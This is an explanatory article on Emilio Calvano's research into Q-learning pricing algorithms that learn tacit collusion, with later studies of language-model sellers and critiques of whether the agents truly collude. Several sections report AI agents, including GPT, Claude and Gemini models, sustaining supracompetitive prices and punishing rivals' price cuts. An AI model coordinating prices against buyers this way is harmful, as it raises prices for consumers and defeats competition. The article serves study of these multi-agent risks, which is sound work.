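# Emilio Calvano's research on pricing algorithms that learn to collude

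## Emilio Calvano, tacit collusion and Q-learning

Emilio Calvano is an Italian economist who studies industrial organisation, or how firms compete, particularly in digital markets. Since 2018 Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello have investigated whether pricing algorithms, the programs many online sellers use to set prices, can learn to keep prices high together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), they put simple learning programs into a simulated market and instructed them only to maximise profit. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level without communicating.

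Calvano finished his doctorate at Toulouse in November 2008, according to a curriculum vitae on the website of Italy's competition authority, the AGCM. After a year at Harvard and periods at Bocconi University in Milan and at Naples, he moved to Bologna in April 2016 and became a full professor at Rome Tor Vergata in December 2021. He is now a full professor at Luiss, also in Rome, and remains associate faculty at the Toulouse School of Economics. His earlier papers cover the pricing of payment cards (with Özlem Bedre-Defolie), advertising and media competition (with Susan Athey and Joshua Gans) and the advantages of incumbent platforms (with Gary Biglaiser and Jacques Crémer). In 2023, the European Research Council awarded him a 1.9 million euro Advanced Grant for work on artificial intelligence and markets, according to Luiss' *Emilio Calvano* page. Luiss' *European Projects* lists both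 pricing and recommendation systems, the algorithms that suggest products to shoppers, as subjects of the project. The same four economists have since written a paper on how recommendation systems affect competition.

### What economists mean by collusion

At the competitive price, or Nash price, no seller can increase its current profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

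The cause of high prices matters because prices can be high without collusion. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, gives the example of firms that persuade a government to impose a price floor. Regulation then keeps their prices above the competitive level. A seller can also charge too much on its own and lose money as a result.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by the strategies behind the prices. Sellers collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, in which a seller that keeps its price high can expect its rivals to do the same, and a seller that undercuts them can expect them to lower their prices in return. In Harrington's simplest version, all sellers charge the high price until one undercuts, and the competitive price from then on. The punishment can also be a short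 price war followed by a return to high prices. No court will enforce such an arrangement, so the punishment must cost a seller more than it gains by undercutting, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out.

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices up without any agreement or communication. Most countries do not treat it as illegal. Denicolò and Calvano explain the reasoning in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*. Tacit collusion is usually thought to be unlikely among humans and nearly impossible to detect, so an aggressive policy would mostly condemn innocent firms. This argument would be weaker if software colluded easily.

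The definition also matters in practice. A program that charges high prices because it has not learned that undercutting pays is losing its owner money, and the owner will probably replace it. But if undercutting really would bring retaliation, the owner has no reason to change anything, and the high prices can last.

### The debate before 2020

By 2015, over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items sampled on Amazon had automated their prices. That year two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of Tennessee, warned of several ways in which software could restrict competition. Some were easy for the law to handle, such as a cartel whose members use computers to carry out a deal they have already made. The hard case was what Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, called the autonomous machine. Each firm independently installs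 a self-learning program and tells it to maximise profit, and the programs arrive at high prices on their own. There is then no agreement or intention to collude for a prosecutor to prove. Ezrachi and Stucke thought fast software was well suited to tacit collusion, because it can match a rival's price cut before the rival has won many customers, but they did not claim that the programs were bound to collude.

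Sceptics, including the economists Kühn, Tadelis and Schwalbe, doubted that programs could learn to collude. Denicolò and Calvano report the argument that coordinating without communication is very difficult even for very capable software, especially when demand is uncertain. Simulations had produced high prices, but most departed from the standard economic model of collusion, in which all sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time. Many had sellers take turns instead, each committing to its price for two periods, and that commitment may itself make coordination easier. The sceptics also suspected that the simulated programs had merely failed to learn the competitive outcome, in which case better software would eliminate the high prices.

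One of the earliest simulations, in Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), shows why that suspicion was reasonable. It used Q-learning, the method Calvano's group later adopted, which learns by trial and error and keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. The agents chose how much to produce. The market price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Under these conditions, two competing firms would together make 24 units and sell them at 16, while a monopolist would make 18 and sell them at 22.

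Waltman's thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprints the study and gives the results after a million rounds. Pairs of agents that remembered the previous round and cared about future profit produced 19.6 units on average, for a price of about 20.4. Pairs with no memory and the same learning rate produced 20.8 units, for a price of about 19.2. Waltman and Kaymak counted both results as collusive because they applied the term to any joint profit above the competitive level. The second result cannot meet Harrington's definition, since an agent that does not remember what its rival did cannot punish it.

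Waltman and Kaymak's own explanation of the memoryless result involves no punishment either. They analysed a reduced version with two firms and two output levels, the competitive one and a lower one. The firms spend most of their time at low output because they rarely experiment there. Each firm experiments less often the larger the gap between the estimated values of its two options, and that gap is more than twice as large at low output as at competitive output. When Waltman and Kaymak fixed the rate of experimentation instead, the firms typically spent most of their time at the competitive level, since one firm's experiment is enough to upset low output, while both must experiment at the same moment to discover the gains from leaving competitive output.

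Calvano and colleagues suspected that the agents had failed to learn an optimal strategy. They also wrote that agents without memory or foresight cut output further than the others, but the published tables only partly support this. It holds for memoryless agents in markets of four or five firms, but with two firms, the far-sighted agents with memory cut output most. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at prices and quantities, and had left open whether learning programs could arrive at strategies that punish.

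### The simulated market

The baseline market of the 2020 experiment has two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both sellers set a price at the same time, and each potential buyer takes one product, the other, or neither. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand and use it widely in empirical work. The 2 stands for the quality of each product and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different buyers consider the products. The closer it is to zero, the more completely buyers switch to the cheaper seller. Profit per period is the margin times the share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁. These figures give a competitive price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925.

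| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of buyers | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 |
| Seller undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 62% | 0.412 |
| Seller stays at the monopoly price while its rival undercuts | 1.925 | 1.66 | 22% | 0.201 |

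At the monopoly price of 1.925, each seller earns about 50% more than under competition, but each also has an incentive to undercut the other. If the rival stays at 1.925, a seller's best price for a single period is about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and leaves the rival earning less than it would under competition.

Whether the temptation wins depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to today's. Suppose that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, a punishment known as a grim trigger. A seller that never cheats earns 0.337 in every period, which is worth 0.337/(1 − δ) today. A seller that cheats earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every period after that, worth 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ). Staying loyal is better when

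δ > (0.412 − 0.337) ÷ (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold for the discount factor δ, about 0.4. Their baseline sets δ at 0.95, where keeping to the monopoly price is worth about 6.7 and cheating about 4.6, so the monopoly price is easy to sustain in principle. At a δ of 0.35, cheating is worth slightly more, 0.53 against 0.52. A seller with a δ of zero ignores future profits, so no threat can deter it from cheating.

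### How the programs learn

The calculation above assumes a seller that knows the demand formula and what its rival will do. A Q-learning program lacks this knowledge and relies on its table, which it fills in from experience.

Calvano and colleagues allow each seller 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43, just below the competitive price, to about 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Each program's memory goes back one period, so a "situation" is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. There are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and with 15 possible prices in each, the table has 3,375 cells. One period of memory is enough for a version of the grim trigger, in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers did so last time and the competitive price otherwise.

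Each cell holds a number Q(s, a), an estimate of all present and future profit, discounted by δ, from charging price a in situation s. At the start the cells contain what a seller would earn if its rival priced at random for ever. After each period the program changes one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

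π is the profit just earned, and s′ is the situation that the period's prices have created. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for that new situation, which is the program's current estimate of the value of future profits. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new evidence shifts the old estimate. If α is too high, new evidence overwrites what the program learned earlier. The paper's detailed analysis sets α at 0.15.

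Take an invented case. Both sellers charged roughly the monopoly price last period, and the cell for cutting to 1.66 in that situation stands at 6.00. The program makes the cut and earns 0.412. The highest number in the table for the new situation, in which this seller has just charged 1.66 and its rival has not moved, is 5.00. The cell becomes

0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 5.00) = 5.10 + 0.77 = 5.87

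The estimate has gone down, even though the cut earned more than the monopoly price would have, because the cut led to a situation with lower expected future profits, which count far more than one period's gain. If the rival regularly answers cuts with its own, the estimates for that situation will stay low. Through repeated updates, the program can then learn to rate undercutting below leaving the price alone, without anyone having described the threat of retaliation to it.

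For this to work, the program must sometimes try prices that look inferior, or it might never correct an early estimate that was wrong. In period t, it ignores its table with probability e^(−βt) and picks one of the 15 prices at random, each with equal chance. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest number in the table. In the detailed analysis, β is 0.000004, so the first choices are entirely random, about 67 percent are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent are after a million. Through random exploration alone, the program visits each cell about 20 times on average, by which point the starting value makes up less than 4 percent of the estimate.

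Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell at a time, and adding a third seller would expand the table to about 50,000 cells. Calvano and colleagues used it anyway because it is popular among computer scientists, has few settings with clear economic meanings, and shares its basic architecture with the programs that mastered Go and Atari video games.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learning program in a stable environment will, under certain conditions, find the best possible strategy. Their proof does not apply to two programs that learn at the same time, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. If a program estimates the value of undercutting while its rival is still pricing at random, that estimate is out of date once the rival begins to retaliate. The rival's exploration also adds noise to the profits the program learns from. No general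 theorem guarantees that two such programs will settle on stable strategies, or that either will end with a good reply to the other if they do. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to run the programs and check both points afterwards.

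## What pricing agents learn in simulated markets

Calvano and colleagues ran the programs for 1,000 sessions at each point on a grid of 100 learning rates α, from 0.025 to 0.25, by 100 values of β, which controls how fast exploration declines. A session ended once each program's preferred price in all 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly every session met this condition. It took about 400,000 periods where exploration was brief, several million where it was extensive, and 850,000 on average at the midpoint of the grid.

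The paper measures the outcome by the profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1, or 100 percent, under full collusion. Across the grid, the average Δ lay between 70 and 90 percent. In the setting the paper analyses in detail, it was 85 percent, a profit of about 0.32 per period instead of the competitive 0.223. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Both sellers ended on the same constant price in only 28 percent of these sessions. In another 37 percent they held two different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, usually over two periods.

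Calvano and colleagues checked whether the programs were making mistakes by calculating the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions of the main setting, both programs played a best reply in the situations that arose, so neither could gain by changing (a Nash equilibrium on the path of play). The average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2 percent. Profits were also practically the same in the equilibrium sessions as in the others, so mistakes do not explain the high prices.

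The programs very rarely met a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires a best reply in all 225 situations, including those that never arise once prices have settled. So some of the learned punishments were not strictly in the punisher's own interest, although the theory of collusion requires them to be. The average loss from not playing a best reply was still below 2 percent over all situations.

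### The forced-deviation test

The forced-deviation test shows what would happen if one seller cheated. It starts from a finished session, with both sellers at their long-run prices. In period 1, the researchers force one program to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period alone, while the rival keeps to its learned strategy. From period 2, the first program returns to its learned strategy too, and the researchers track both prices.

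The most common shared price was 1.78. When one seller cut its price from there, the rival lowered its own by about 13 percent in the next period, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. In that same period, the deviating seller raised its price if it had cut to 1.43 and lowered it further if it had cut only to 1.74, ending up just above its rival either way. Both prices then climbed back, usually within 5 to 7 periods. The deviating seller lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Across all 1,000 sessions, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

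Calvano and colleagues find the shallow cuts especially informative because prices that were merely drifting back to a resting point would not first move further away from it. The deviating program also lowers its price in period 2, before it has observed any retaliation, which suggests that it has learned to expect some. Critics have since proposed other explanations for the pattern.

No session produced a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to any deviation with permanent punishment. The programs tried random prices throughout their training, and under a grim trigger, a single one would have ended cooperation until both happened to explore prices that restored it. Instead, they learned to restart cooperation. In 92 percent of sessions, their strategies led back to the long-run prices from all 225 situations.

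### Changes to the market

Prices fall when sellers care little about the future, as expected if the fear of punishment keeps prices high. At a discount factor δ of 0.35, Δ drops to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could arise because the 15 permitted prices do not include the exact competitive price. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, also price close to the competitive level, unlike Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless agents. Contrary to the theory, Δ rises slightly again as δ falls towards zero. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also makes the programs overwrite old information too quickly.

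| Change to the main setting | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| Large random shifts in total demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A seller enters and exits at random | Below 60% |

The figures for three and four sellers partly reflect poorer learning, because the tables are much larger and the agents explored no more. With more exploration, three sellers reach about 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more of it.

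Random entry and exit disrupted the agents' strategies the most. Fewer than 10 percent of those sessions ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Profits still stayed well above the competitive level, so in this market high profits are weak evidence that punishment is effective.

Calvano and colleagues also paired trained programs with rivals they had not trained against, with exploration switched off. Δ fell from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but to a somewhat lower level than before. The programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. This limits what a firm could gain by training its software before using it, although some of the training evidently carries over.

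The authors' main caveat is that the programs learn slowly. They designed the experiment to show what the programs eventually learn, so they let the programs interact for as long as learning took. This was hundreds of thousands of periods, which would amount to several years or more even if each period lasted only a few minutes. However, profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle.

### When sellers cannot see what their rivals did

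In the 2020 experiment, each program saw its rival's exact price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues removed that information in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020; journal version 2021). They adapted Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, in which firms choose quantities and the price depends partly on random demand. Two sellers each choose an output between 70 and 105. The market price is the demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal chance, minus total output. Each seller would produce 100 under competition and 75 under full collusion.

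Each program remembers only the last market price, which can be ambiguous. If a seller produces 80 and the price is 130, its rival may have produced 80 while demand was low, or cheated by producing 100 while demand was high.

The programs still reached a Δ of 76 percent, compared with 80 percent when they could observe each other's output under the same random demand. This gap probably understates the effect of imperfect monitoring, because a program that stores only one price has a much smaller table to fill and so learns more easily. With constant demand, where the price fully reveals output, the smaller table raised Δ from 84 to 90 percent. Allowing for this, Calvano and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring lowers Δ by about 9 percentage points. With larger demand shocks, of up to a sixth of average demand in either direction, Δ was 72 percent, compared with 84 percent under perfect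 monitoring.

The programs also had to find a way to end price wars despite their limited memory. In Green and Porter's model, a low price sets off a price war that lasts for a fixed number of periods, after which the firms return to low output. A program that remembers only one period cannot count how long the war has lasted. If it responded to every low price with the same high output, the price would stay low and the war would never end.

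The learned strategies tie the severity of the punishment to the price. The lower the last price, the more each seller produces. After a sharp fall both produce much more, but the price recovers slightly, so they produce a little less in the next period, and the price rises again. The punishment fades until output is back at its old level, without the sellers having to track how long it has lasted. A chance fall in demand sets off the same price war as cheating does. This is unavoidable, since a seller could otherwise cheat and have the low price mistaken for the result of weak demand.

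### Faster learning programs

Q-learning is slow partly because it treats the prices 1.78 and 1.82 as unrelated options. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced it with soft actor-critic, which uses one neural network to estimate the value of any price in any situation and another to choose the price. Adjusting the estimate for one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the program learns where to explore instead of trying all prices equally.

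In the same two-seller market, Frick's programs could reach collusive outcomes within about 50,000 periods (almost six years if prices change once an hour), compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. But their average Δ was only about 30 percent, below the roughly 40 percent that sellers picking prices at random would have reached. Individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 percent. A forced price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests, compared with more than 95 percent in the 2020 experiment. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, so the programs were giving up very little.

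Frick also tried another modern method, proximal policy optimisation. It passed a Δ of 80 percent in around 5,000 periods, but it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut it without being punished. The study shows that algorithms can reach high prices quickly and can learn to punish faster than Q-learning does, but the method that reached high prices fastest did not use punishment.

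### Language models as sellers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set prices without first training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes. The researchers instructed each copy to pursue long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, give the demand formula, or reveal that the competitor was a program.

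Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit came first, and the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but the profit-first version led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. A merchant could easily choose either wording without suspecting that it would affect prices.

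The agents' notes sometimes included warnings about price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound sessions to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much, so the written plans have a modest influence on prices.

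The evidence for actual punishment was weaker. When the rival's price was 10 cents lower in the previous period, an agent with the profit-first instructions charged about 1 cent less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that prices also move together when sellers care only about current profit. They obtained a similar pattern from a language model instructed to consider only current profit.

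Tran and Yu instead used a version of the forced-deviation test. They copied a running market, made one seller cut its price in the copy, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. A seller maximising only its current profit would respond to a price cut with one roughly 30 to 45 percent as large. Q-learning programs responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, which made cheating unprofitable. This agrees with the 2020 result. Of nine language-model agents that had received instructions but no training in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Fish and colleagues report that their findings on high prices hold for GPT-5.2. The disagreement is unresolved because Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

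Tran and Yu then trained one version of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each version later competed against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. These similar prices and profits did not show that the pairs responded differently to price cuts. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither seller responded when the other cut its price, so cutting the price was profitable. The sellers trained against the undercutting rival matched cuts, which made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

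Calvano and colleagues wondered whether their programs coordinated easily because they were all the same kind. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) examined that question using inexpensive language models from four companies (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek). It tested eleven mixes of models, with 20 runs per mix, and in each run four sellers competed for 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows results for eight of the mixes over the last 50 periods.

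| Sellers in the market | Average price | Average Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
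| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Over all runs, Δ averaged 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in uniform ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market, but the evidence that other mixes reduced collusion is weaker. GPT's Δ was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, not because of competition.

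The opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini always began at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. The two models lowered their prices during the first 30 periods or so and then almost stopped reacting. From then on, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged about six cents more and earned less, and its high price mostly benefited DeepSeek, which it rarely punished. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all four sellers stayed at 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

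### From pricing to multi-agent risk

Researchers who study the risks of interacting AI systems have taken up the 2020 experiment. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents may cooperate where people want them to compete. They call the last kind collusion and give markets as the example. They cite Calvano and colleagues, among others, for the possibility that groups develop "goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". They also conclude that making each system serve its own user will not be enough, and that developers should test systems together as well.

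*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling collusion among language models, also cites the 2020 result. It describes work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. This also harms consumers, even though the platforms and sellers have no explicit agreement.

The pricing experiments support the claim that harm can arise even when each agent does what its owner asked. Every Q-learning program had instructions to maximise its own profit, and most came close to doing so given how the rival behaved. Buyers paid higher prices as a result, and no program had instructions to consider their interests. Rematching the programs showed that the high prices depended largely on the particular pair, so testing one program alone would miss the problem. Fish and colleagues point out that merchants who use language models could cause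 the same harm while all acting in good faith. But some of the high prices in later studies were bad for the sellers' owners as well as their customers, as when the Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00.

The punishments that Calvano and colleagues found are evidence of learned strategies, which is enough to meet an economist's definition of collusion but not to show that the agents learned to conspire. A conspiracy requires some shared understanding, and a Q-learning agent has only its table, which represents the rival as a past price and contains no agreement. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs neither communicate nor are conscious.

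Language models write about cooperation and price wars, but what they write is a poor guide to how they set prices. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek mentioned collusion in its notes in 34 percent of periods, more often than any other model, yet markets with only DeepSeek sellers were far more competitive than those with only Claude or Gemini. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when a rival cut its price.

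## Whether the simulated agents really collude

Agents may keep their prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, or because they have not learned that undercutting pays. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. Their critics accept that the simulated prices are high but doubt that punishment keeps them there.

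### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raised an early objection using a simulated electricity market. A small number of learning agents operated batteries, buying power to store and sell later. The agents knew only past market prices and their own payoffs, and were instructed only to maximise profit. They quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy, since an agent that has rarely tried the competitive alternative may never learn that it is better. They also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the agents were still learning.

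If the same were true of Calvano's market, more exploration should lower prices, but it mostly did not. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain Δ tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low, and that more extensive exploration also made best replies more common. However, in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) describe a study in which Q-learning agents that explored enough at random did not collude. The 2023 article does not cite Abada and Lambin, so its experiments on exploration address their argument only indirectly.

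### High prices where punishment is impossible

The 2023 article mainly addresses *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022). Their basic market has two sellers of identical products. Each unit costs 2 to make, buyers will pay up to 10, and the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. The agents gave no weight to future profit, so no threat could deter them from undercutting, yet they settled on prices far above cost.

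These agents learned only from the prices they charged. In a second version, each agent also worked out what every other price would have earned against its rival's latest price. Prices then fell quickly to just above cost. Telling the agents only that demand falls as the price rises also lowered prices considerably.

Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to the agents' starting values. Asker's agents began with very high estimates of what each price would earn, a method called optimistic initialisation. Whatever price an agent tries, it earns less than estimated, lowers its estimate for that price and moves on to another, so it explores without making random choices. But a low estimate may persist after the conditions that produced it have changed. Suppose an agent tries a price of 8 while its rival charges 5. It sells nothing, and its estimate for 8 falls. If both sellers later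 charge 9, a cut to 8 would win the whole market, but the old estimate can keep the agent from trying it again.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied how such errors can persist in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. According to Calvano and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza's agents had no memory and should have learned to defect, but could end up alternating between cooperation and defection. Each agent updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, and the estimate for defection changes faster. The agents' errors also become linked. If both tend to defect at the same times, each associates defection with low profit, even though its rival's defection lowered that profit. The agents learned to defect when they explored more at random or had neutral starting values.

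To separate the two kinds of collusion, Calvano and colleagues tested both methods of exploration in a market like Asker's, with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Agents without memory that explored at random almost always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. With 100 permitted prices instead of 15, their prices came even closer to cost. Agents with optimistic starting values kept their prices well above cost.

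The researchers then gave the agents a memory of one period. When the agents explored at random, prices were competitive at a low discount factor δ and rose as δ increased, until patient agents earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when δ was close to zero. In the forced-deviation test, the patient agents that had explored at random punished a price cut, but the optimistic agents without memory or concern for the future did not.

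This is good evidence that random exploration prevents the particular error Asker and colleagues found. It is weaker evidence that patient agents make no errors of their own, because their task is harder. An agent without memory has 15 estimates to learn, and one with memory has 3,375. An impatient agent with memory has the same number, but it only needs to learn what each price earns now, while a patient agent must also learn how each price affects later profits.

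The two groups also disagree about how much random exploration helps. When Asker and colleagues added it to their optimistic agents for twice as long as the original agents had taken to settle, prices fell only partly. They also found that the threat of lower future profit was one source of high prices when agents remembered past prices and valued future profit. But much of the increase also appeared in versions without memory, where agents could not punish each other.

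The distinction also affects one of the 2020 results. As a robustness check, Calvano and colleagues set the starting values high, switched off random exploration, and reported that the agents "learn to collude almost perfectly". After the 2023 experiments, high profits under those conditions are no longer evidence of genuine collusion.

### Checking every strategy

With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to examine one by one. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, therefore allowed each seller only the competitive price and the monopoly price. An agent that remembers one period then has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs. In at most three of these pairs is each strategy a best reply to the other in every situation, and in all three both sellers use the same strategy:

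- **Always low:** charge the competitive price whatever happens.
- **Grim trigger:** charge the high price until someone cuts, then the low price for good.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift:** charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price if they did not. A cut leads to one period of low prices, after which both return to the high price.

In 41 percent of 1,000 runs, both agents ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4 percent ended in grim trigger and 3.6 percent in always low. The remaining 53 percent or so did not end in an equilibrium, though they could still have high prices. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the agents do not systematically learn to collude. They also show that strategies without collusion can produce the price pattern seen in the forced-deviation test, so the pattern alone is not proof of a reward-punishment scheme.

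Their standard covers every situation, so it is stricter than the one that half the 2020 sessions met. Their figures also contain some of the best evidence for genuine collusion. Runs ended in one of the two punishing strategies 1 percent of the time when exploration was very short, 46 percent in the main setting and about 55 percent when exploration was longest. If these strategies were only a product of too little exploration, more exploration should have made them rarer.

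The two-price market also helps explain why learning takes so long. Rewarding a rival for a high price is pointless while the rival mostly chooses at random. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once random choices fall below about 52 percent of the total, and win-stay, lose-shift only once they fall below 29 percent. After that, both agents must happen to try the high price together, often more than once, before either learns that it is profitable.

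In the version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in June 2026, the three researchers argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too late to matter to the firm's own objective. With a δ of 0.95, profit earned 100 periods from now is weighted at only 0.6 percent, while the 2020 agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods. This is a fair criticism of the program as a way of maximising discounted profit, but it has less force for the program's owner, who may care about next year's profit even if the software changes prices every few minutes.

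They also object that both sellers must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although the first alternative pricing rule they tried performed better. They think firms would probably need an explicit agreement to be so closely matched.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

The most detailed challenge came in late 2026, in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They rebuilt the 2020 market, trained 1,024 pairs of agents, and switched off learning and exploration before the tests. Their index was based on price instead of profit, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

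The original forced-deviation result held up. After one seller was forced to cut its price for one period, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both sellers later returned to their old prices. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested whether an agent could earn more with a different strategy. A frozen rival responds to each pair of past prices in a fixed way, so they could calculate the best reply exactly. Switching to it raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 93.7 percent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

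This 17.5 percent gain is large. It would raise the profit of an agent earning 0.32 per period, as in the 2020 experiment, to about 0.38, more than the 0.337 each seller earns when both charge the monopoly price. The forced-deviation test does not detect this opportunity because it returns the agent to its old strategy after one period, while the best plan takes the rival's reaction into account and keeps adjusting. The learned strategies therefore deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of moves.

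### Responses to price rises

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already found that price rises set off the same price wars as cuts. When they moved the range of permitted prices below the competitive level, the agents even punished increases towards that level, although higher prices would have benefited both sellers.

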